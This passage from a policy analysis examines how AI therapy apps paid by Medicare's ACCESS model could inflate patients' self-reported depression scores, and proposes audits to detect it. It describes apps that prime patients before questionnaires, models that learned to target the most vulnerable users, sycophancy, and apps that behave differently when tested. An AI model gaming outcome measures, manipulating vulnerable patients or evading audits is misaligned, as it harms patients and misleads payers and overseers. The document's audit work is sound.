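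A fixed five-point target also makes some patients more attractive to organisations than others. Patients who start at 10 have to halve their score, but those who start at 20 need to lower it by only a quarter. CMS wanted targets that would not lead organisations to avoid the sickest patients, and it probably succeeded. However, patients with high first scores also see the largest falls by chance.

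### Which kinds of inflation the rules reach

| Source of inflation | Do the rules reach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or altered scores | Yes | CMS can check records and recover payments |
| Reworded questions or preselected answers | Yes | CMS fixes the form and asks for screenshots |
| Leading remarks just before the questions | No | The wording rules cover only the questionnaire |
| Politeness and gratitude towards the app | No | The operator collects the answers |
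| Guessing the hoped-for answer | No | The operator may show patients their progress first |
| Wanting to look well | Slightly | A web form lets patients answer in private |
| A favourable moment | No | The operator chooses the day |
| Missing answers | Mostly | Dropouts count as failures, but patients who become ineligible do not |
| High first answers and regression to the mean | Not in the payment | Medicare compares patients only with their own baseline |
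| A more lenient standard or a distorted memory | No | Asking the same questions again cannot reveal either |

The exception for ineligible patients matters because it includes patients with suicidal thoughts, who cannot be in the depression track. That is a reasonable safety rule, since they need more care than an app can give. CMS's *Application Programming Interface (API) Implementation and Data Submission Technical Office Hour* (2026) lists "no longer clinically eligible" as one of four reasons a participant may remove a patient. The participant must supply a diagnosis code and an explanation.

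These patients then leave the calculation, so excluding the people with the worst outcomes raises the operator's success rate. If 48 of an operator's 100 patients succeed, it earns 96% of the full payment. If five of the others become suicidal and leave the track, the rate rises to 48 out of 95, or 50.5%, and the operator earns the full amount.

At the end of treatment, each patient answers a single question, the Patient Global Impression of Change, on a seven-point scale from "very much improved" to "very much worse". To check whether its targets are set at the right level, CMS also plans to compare these answers with changes in the questionnaire scores and learn how large a fall patients consider meaningful. Any answer counts towards success, so the operator gains nothing directly from a favourable one.

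But this question is another self-report that the same operator collects, and it asks patients to remember how they felt months ago. If grateful patients say they are "much improved" after their scores fall by three points, CMS could conclude that a three-point drop is enough and lower the target for everyone. The comparison would be sounder if CMS also had a clinician's rating for some of the patients.

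The best protection in ACCESS is its evaluation. CMS randomly assigns people who try to enrol. Initially, 90% can join and 10% must wait 12 months but keep all their usual Medicare benefits. Comparing the two groups can therefore separate the effect of treatment from natural recovery and regression to the mean. The evaluators will use Medicare claims, surveys and other data, some of which do not depend on the operator.

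However, the evaluation cannot correct individual payments, and it is much more useful for judging the whole model than a single operator. If 500 people apply to one operator, about 50 will be in the control group. Even if an independent survey gave all 500 the PHQ-9, the difference between the groups would have to be about 2.1 points or more for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. CMS may also change the ratio or stop randomising in later years.

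From winter 2028, CMS will publish each organisation's results, adjusted for differences between patients, so that patients and doctors can compare organisations. The results will come from scores that the organisations submit, so an operator that inflates its patients' reports could attract more patients as well as more money.

### Whether the AI therapist may ask the questions

CMS has not stated whether an AI voice agent that treats a patient may also read her the PHQ-9. Its rules allow participants to collect questionnaires through a web portal, or to start with the web and follow up by telephone, on paper or by post. CMS describes the telephone option only as "voice-only" and does not say whether the voice must be human or whether the patient's therapist may ask the questions.

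Read literally, the rules require a service to try collecting scores online before using the telephone, so a telephone therapist such as Limbic's could read out the questions only to patients who had not answered online. No published rule separates the therapy session from the questionnaire. An agent could spend 20 minutes discussing the progress a patient has made and then read all nine items exactly as written.

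Some companies offer to score patients without the form. Videra Health (2026) markets its product for ACCESS with the example of a patient who talks into her phone for about five minutes, after which an AI produces a PHQ-9 and a GAD-7 score. If the AI infers the scores from free conversation, the patient has not chosen among the four fixed answers, which seems to violate CMS's ban on changing the questions and answer options. If the AI asks the items word for word, it might comply. CMS has promised more guidance on each questionnaire, which could settle both issues. A simple rule would bar the system that treats a patient from asking her the questions or accessing her answers before she submits them.

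### Why CMS pays this way, and what critics say

CMS had good reasons to pay for results. Medicare usually pays for each service, and a human therapist can hold only so many sessions a week, but software has no such limit. If Medicare paid for each app session, the operator could earn more by providing more sessions, whether or not they helped, and CMS expected costs to rise sharply.

CMS also considered the existing contracts in which large groups of providers share any savings with Medicare. It found them too complex for many technology companies, and feared that each group would choose one supplier and shut out the rest. CMS looked for measures that are valid, reliable and responsive to change, but also common and easy to collect. The PHQ-9 is more common and easier to collect than any clinical interview.

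ACCESS also moves partway towards the fixed payment that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory can favour. An operator that bills for the full year keeps half of the payment however its patients score, so less money depends on the questionnaire than "payment by results" implies.

The published criticism has mostly been about money. *‘The economics just don’t work’*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes how one executive, Ms Kremer, welcomed ACCESS as a significant step forward but was disappointed when she saw what it paid. *Assessing ACCESS*, from the health policy consultancy McDermott+, reports concerns about strict reporting requirements and about payments that do not rise for patients with more severe conditions.

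At $180 a year, an organisation can afford very little of a clinician's time, which favours services where software both treats patients and asks them whether they have improved. Two 40-minute interviews per patient, at $100 an hour, would cost $133. Independent interviews for every patient are therefore unrealistic unless CMS pays for them separately, though it could interview only a sample.

Professional bodies have been more positive. CMS lists the American Psychiatric Association and Mental Health America among the societies that support its efforts to give patients access to technology-supported care, though this does not mean they endorse how ACCESS collects its scores.

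### What England's experience suggests

England has judged a large therapy programme by patients' questionnaires for much longer. In NHS Talking Therapies, patients fill in the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire at every session, usually for the therapist who is treating them. The national target has been for half of those who finish a course of treatment to recover. A patient counts as recovered if they start above the cutoff on at least one questionnaire and finish below the cutoff on both.

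Collecting scores at every session largely prevents missing final scores. When a patient stops coming, the service still has the score from the last visit, so nearly everyone who attends at least twice has a score before and after treatment. ACCESS requires scores only once a quarter, so patients have many more chances to drop out before giving a final score.

One objection in the dispute over what the English recovery rate means is that it covers only people who finish a course of treatment. Finishing can mean attending as few as two treatment sessions, but many who enter the service never get that far. If 55 of every 100 people who start go on to finish, and half of those recover, the official rate is 50%, but only about 28% of the people who started have recovered. Some of those who didn't finish may have needed only one session of advice, so the remaining 72% should not all be counted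 as failures.

ACCESS is stricter here. To earn full payment with the same 55 finishers, an operator would need 50 of them to meet their targets. But each patient's target is easier to meet. Nora's fall from 16 to 11 counts as a success for Medicare, even though she would not count as recovered in England because her score is still above the cutoff of 10.

Critics such as Scott also doubt the answers themselves, but the Office for National Statistics' analysis of tax records suggests that the scores contain some real information. Neither source is enough to determine how much the reported improvement exceeds the real one, because the programme has no untreated control group and no routine independent ratings.

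England's record is only partly encouraging for ACCESS. An English therapist may hope for good scores, and a service that misses the target may come under pressure, but each therapist influences only their own patients. An ACCESS operator can compare versions of its software across thousands of patients and then give them all the version that produces the most five-point falls in score.

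## Audit designs that detect and deter inflated outcomes

CMS can already audit an ACCESS operator and confirm that Nora ticked the boxes that add up to 11. To find out whether 11 fairly measures her depression, someone has to measure her again, vary who asks her, search the operator's scores for odd patterns, or examine the app.

### Measuring a random sample again

When the operator submits final scores, an outside assessor picks some of the patients at random. Within a few days, the assessor asks them the nine questions again and compares the new scores with the operator's. The operator doesn't know in advance whom the assessor will contact.

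A small random sample is enough to catch an operator that invents or alters scores. If 5% of its records are materially inflated, the chance that 59 checks find only sound records is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 checks find at least one inflated record with 95% probability. The number of checks needed is about the same for an operator with 2,000 patients as for one with 200,000. If only 1% of records are inflated, 299 checks are needed.

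This calculation assumes that the assessor always recognises an inflated record. That is realistic for an invented score, because the patient can say she never filled in the form. Subtler inflation is harder to recognise because a patient's honest scores also vary. Under the assumptions used earlier for ACCESS, about 8% of patients would score at least five points higher the second time by chance. Checking 59 patients of an honest operator would therefore find about five suspicious records.

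Averages are more reliable. With 200 patients, chance typically moves the average gap between the two scores by only about 0.2 points, so an average gap of a full point is strong evidence that something is wrong.

The assessor also has to choose how long to wait. If Nora answers again the next day, both questionnaires cover nearly the same 14 days, but she may repeat the answers she remembers. After ten days she is less likely to remember them, but only four of the 14 days overlap.

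Re-measurement can also expose an operator that questioned a patient on a good day or submitted the lowest of several scores, because her next score will tend to return to her usual level. Re-measurement misses any change that affects both questionnaires, such as a more lenient standard for what counts as a bad night.

### How large the penalty has to be

Checks deter an operator only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Half of the $180 that an operator can earn from a patient's first year depends on results, so $90 is at stake. If an insurer checks 5% of patients, an operator that inflates one score has a 5% chance of being penalized, so the penalty must exceed $90/0.05, or $1,800. However, CMS applies its cut only to Medicare's 80% share, so the amount at stake is actually $72 and the penalty need only exceed $1,440.

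Taking back the payment is far too weak a deterrent, because it would cost the operator an average of $4.50 for each score it inflates, compared with a gain of $90. Near the 50% threshold, where one more success can be worth $288, the penalty would have to exceed $5,760. All of these required penalties double if the checks recognise only half of the inflated scores. However, CMS can also expel an operator for poor performance or breaches of integrity, which could cost a large company much more than any of these sums.

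Honest scores vary so much that large penalties for single records would be unfair. An insurer could reserve large penalties for invented scores and otherwise base penalties on an operator's average gap. An operator may not know that its best-scoring version inflates answers, and a penalty gives it a reason to check.

Economists study this kind of problem as costly state verification. In Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, one party knows something, such as the size of a loss, that the other can learn only by paying for a check. If certain claims always trigger a check, the best contract resembles an insurance policy with a deductible. The policyholder bears small losses without an inspection, and the insurer inspects when someone files a claim.

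Townsend then shows that random checks can do better than guaranteed ones. When a check is guaranteed, a person who lies loses more than is needed to deter lying. The insurer can therefore check slightly less often without tempting anyone to lie, and save the cost of the skipped checks. If the punishment could be severe enough, checks could become extremely rare.

An operator gains by falsely claiming success, so the insurer should concentrate its checks on successes. If half of the patients succeed, checking 10% of the successes costs the same as checking 5% of all patients, and the penalty needed to deter false claims falls from $1,800 to $900. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) analyses an authority that can check only some of the people who want a share of its resources. The authority's best scheme also uses targeted random audits.

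Both papers assume that a check reveals the truth, but a second questionnaire also has errors. Checking only successes biases the comparison, because some patients count as successes partly because of chance errors in their final scores. If the successful patients' final scores averaged 4 points below the average for all patients, their second scores would be about 0.8 points higher even with an honest operator. Checks on successes are useful for finding invented scores, but an auditor who wants to estimate average inflation should sample from all patients.

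### Randomising who asks

An auditor can measure how much patients' answers depend on who asks by assigning the asker at random. When the final questionnaire is due, a computer randomly assigns half the patients to answer in the operator's app and half to answer to an outside body. The operator and the outside body use the same on-screen form and send the same reminders, and the operator learns each patient's assignment only that day. The auditor does the same in the control group, whose app provides questionnaires but no therapy.

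The invented averages below show how the comparison works.

| Group | App asks | Outside body asks | Gap between askers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 10.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Control | 13.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Apparent benefit of treatment | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Treated patients report 1.5 points less depression to the app than to the outside body. Half a point of that gap also appears in the control group, so it probably comes from something about the app that affects everyone, such as its layout. The other 1.0 point is due to treatment, perhaps because patients have become grateful to the app. The operator's own measurements therefore overstate the benefit by 1.0 point compared with the outside body's.

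Scores tend to spread out during treatment, as some patients recover and others don't, so suppose their standard deviation is 6 points. An auditor then needs about 565 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gap between askers, or about 142 per arm for a 2-point gap. Isolating the part of the gap due to treatment requires more people because it means comparing two gaps, each with its own chance error. Detecting a 1-point difference between them takes about 1,130 people in each of the four groups.

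ACCESS would be a convenient place to try this because CMS already randomly assigns applicants to treatment or a control group. An operator with 500 applicants would have about 450 treated patients, enough to detect an asker gap of about 1.6 points. Its 50 control patients would be too few for the comparison across groups. By pooling data from 20 operators of that size, CMS could detect a treatment-related gap of about 1.1 points.

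The design cannot detect response shift. In the earlier example, half a point of Nora's inflation came from politeness to the app and one and a half points from a more lenient standard. The lenient standard lowers both columns equally, so the auditor would find only the half point.

Missing answers can also distort the result. If 80% of patients reply to the app but only 60% reply to the outside body, the difference between their results will partly reflect who replied. The outside body may therefore need to work harder to reach patients, even if that means sending more reminders than the app does.

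### Too many patients just past the threshold

Statistical screening is the cheapest design because it uses scores that the operator has already submitted. One warning sign is bunching, an unusual concentration of results just past a payment threshold.

Suppose the scores of 1,000 patients fall by an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 5. About 80 patients should show a fall of exactly four points and 78 a fall of exactly five. If the operator changes half of the four-point falls to five-point falls, those numbers become 40 and 118. Chance would almost never produce such an imbalance. Even with 200 patients, the same change would leave 8 four-point falls and 24 five-point falls, which would be enough to raise suspicion.

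An auditor could also look for bunching at other ACCESS thresholds. An unusually large number of baseline scores of exactly 10 would be suspicious, since that score is just enough for the higher first-year payment. CMS could also check whether unusually many operators have success rates just over 50%.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared pollution auditors' readings of airborne particles at factories in Gujarat, India, with independent readings taken soon afterwards. Under the state's usual rules, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the independent readings were.

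Bunching could have occurred without auditors making up numbers if factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set a limit they could narrowly meet. The independent readings ruled out both explanations, because 59% were above the limit.

Bunching in depression scores can also have innocent causes. An operator that submits the first score that meets the target, as ACCESS allows in the second half of the year, will probably have many scores just past it. Bunching is therefore a good reason to re-measure an operator's patients, but not enough to justify a penalty. Screening for bunching also misses an app that lowers everyone's score by two points, because the whole distribution shifts and no spike appears.

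### Symptoms that improve alone

An auditor can also check whether patients' daily functioning improves along with their symptom scores. Patients in the ACCESS depression track complete the WHODAS 2.0, a 12-item World Health Organization questionnaire on functioning, at the start and end of treatment. According to CMS, they only need to complete it at first, and the results may count from the model's second year at the earliest. Until then, an operator earns nothing extra for better answers.

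If an operator's patients report the usual fall in depression but much less than the usual gain in functioning, the auditor should look more closely. The auditor can also compare the fall in depression with patients' use of health services, using Medicare claims. Functioning can take longer to recover than mood, so an operator's result is most informative when compared with those of operators with similar patients. The comparison with functioning also fails if an app makes patients more positive about everything, because the WHODAS, which measures functioning, is a self-report too.

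Another warning sign is that patients who were doing badly, judged by their last quarterly score, are more likely to have no final score. In ACCESS, the auditor would look at patients whom CMS leaves out of the success rate because they became ineligible or moved outside the area where the operator has a licence. Suppose CMS leaves out 10% of the patients who are short of their target, compared with 2% of those who have reached it. Some difference is natural, since patients who get worse are more likely to need other care. The auditor would have to check the diagnoses and addresses to find out whether this explains the whole gap.

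### Reading what the app said before the questions

An AI therapist leaves a complete record of its conversations, which human therapists rarely do. An auditor can use this record to check whether the app behaves differently when a questionnaire is coming up.

The auditor collects conversations from the two days before a questionnaire and others from the same patients at other times. After removing the dates, the auditor asks readers who don't know which conversations came before a questionnaire to mark any praise for progress, reminders of good days or suggestions that the patient is better. If they find such remarks in 40% of the conversations before a questionnaire and 15% of the others, the app is preparing patients for the questions, whether or not anyone designed it to. About 50 conversations of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

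This method misses influence that is equally strong on every day of treatment. If the app plays down Nora's bad nights in every session, the two sets of conversations will look alike. Readers may also find each remark reasonable by itself, since good therapists praise progress too.

### Comparing versions trained with and without the score

Comparing two versions of the app can reveal influence that readers don't recognise. The operator starts with one model and trains two versions, which differ only in whether training rewards lower PHQ-9 scores. A computer then assigns patients to the versions at random, and an outside body arranges blinded interviews in addition to the app's own questionnaires. The results might look like this, with the interview ratings converted to PHQ-9 points:

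| Version | Fall on the app's questionnaire | Fall in blinded interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the score | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Trained with the score | 5.5 | 4.3 |

Rewarding the score added 1.5 points to the reported improvement but only 0.3 to the improvement measured in interviews. About 80% of the extra reported improvement is therefore inflation, or more if the app also influenced what patients told the interviewers. The auditor would need hundreds of patients per version to measure differences this small.

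Choosing between versions can also inflate scores, so the auditor should ask for a log of every comparison, including those with versions the operator rejected. The auditor should also test the final version, with all its changes combined. OpenAI often tests many small changes to a model separately before combining them, and each of the changes behind its sycophantic GPT-4o update had looked beneficial alone.

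If detailed audit results show the operator how every version performs in interviews, the operator could start selecting versions that influence what patients tell interviewers. The auditor could limit this by reporting one average per year.

### When the app misleads only a few patients

An app that inflates the reports of only a few patients is the hardest to catch. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies, while treating the others well. If an app lowered the scores of 2% of its patients by five points and left the other scores unchanged, the average would fall by 0.1 points. An auditor who randomly assigned who asked patients for their scores would need about 56,500 people per arm to detect that difference, even if the inflation disappeared completely when someone other than the app asked.

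Reading transcripts requires a much smaller sample. If the auditor chooses 149 patients at random, there is a 95% chance that the app has targeted at least one of them. Someone must then notice that this patient's conversations differ from those of the other 148.

The auditor can improve the odds by sampling patients who seem most exposed, such as those who live alone or depend heavily on the app. If a fifth of the patients includes everyone the app targets, auditing 29 people from that fifth gives the same 95% chance. The average inflation in that group is 0.5 points, so randomising who asks the questions would take about 2,260 people per arm, which is possible for a large programme.

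The topic of conversation may also help show where an app behaves badly. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of people who asked its Claude models for personal guidance. Sycophancy appeared in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, the two topics that stood out. Sycophancy differs from report inflation, but an auditor of Nora's app might start with conversations about family.

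Auditors can also test the app with invented patients. Two of them send the same messages, except that one also mentions relying on the app for every decision. If the app plays down only that patient's symptoms, the auditor has found targeting without waiting for a real person to be harmed. This test can detect only targeting based on details that the auditor thinks to vary. It may also miss targeting that depends on weeks of conversation, and an app that can distinguish invented patients from real ones may treat them differently.

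### Who audits the auditor

An outside assessor may have its own reasons to report good results. If the operator chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor could lose its contract for reporting poor results. Gujarat's factories had this arrangement with their pollution auditors.

Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. These safeguards didn't work. Factories that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often didn't take all the readings.

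They ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half of which followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

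Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

The calculation resembles the randomised-asker design. Duflo and colleagues subtracted the colleges' readings from the auditors' readings and compared this difference across the two groups of factories. Auditors under the old rules reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the new rules reduced that error by about 70%. But some false reporting continued under the new rules, as 39% of auditors' readings for airborne particles were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

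Pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research centre that runs policy experiments, reports this as a 28% drop. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor whose work was not checked could pocket a higher fee or pass part of it back to the factory, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors were not randomly assigned.

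In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, so that neither auditors nor regulators can choose the assignments. The state's new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### What carries over to AI treatment

ACCESS resembles Gujarat's old system, except that operators don't need to hire an outside auditor. CMS could instead keep a list of independent assessors, assign them to operators at random and pay them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second assessor could repeat a fifth of the interviews.

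This would be affordable for a sample of patients. At the earlier estimate of $133 for two interviews, interviewing 5% of patients would cost less than $7 per enrolled patient, and repeating a fifth of those interviews would add about $1.30. The total is less than 5% of the $180 an operator can earn.

Unannounced assessments would also help, because an operator that doesn't know when an assessor will call can't time a warm conversation for the day before. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could have turned on its filters for the day, but the colleges arrived unannounced.

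The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. Pollution is a physical quantity, so a college could sample the same chimney without relying on what the auditor or the factory said. But two assessors who interview Nora both depend on her account of her nights, so the bonus could reward them for agreeing even if neither had measured her depression accurately.

It is also uncertain whether honest measurement would improve treatment the way it reduced pollution. In the effort model, it would if treatment and work on the answers compete for the same minutes of a session, but not if doing less of one makes the other no easier. If an operator can no longer reach the 50% threshold by inflating scores, it may also have to help more patients, though it might leave the programme if that is too expensive.

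Even a well-designed audit could weaken over time. Duflo and colleagues, who measured two years of results, warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. Assigning the second assessor at random as well would make such collusion harder.
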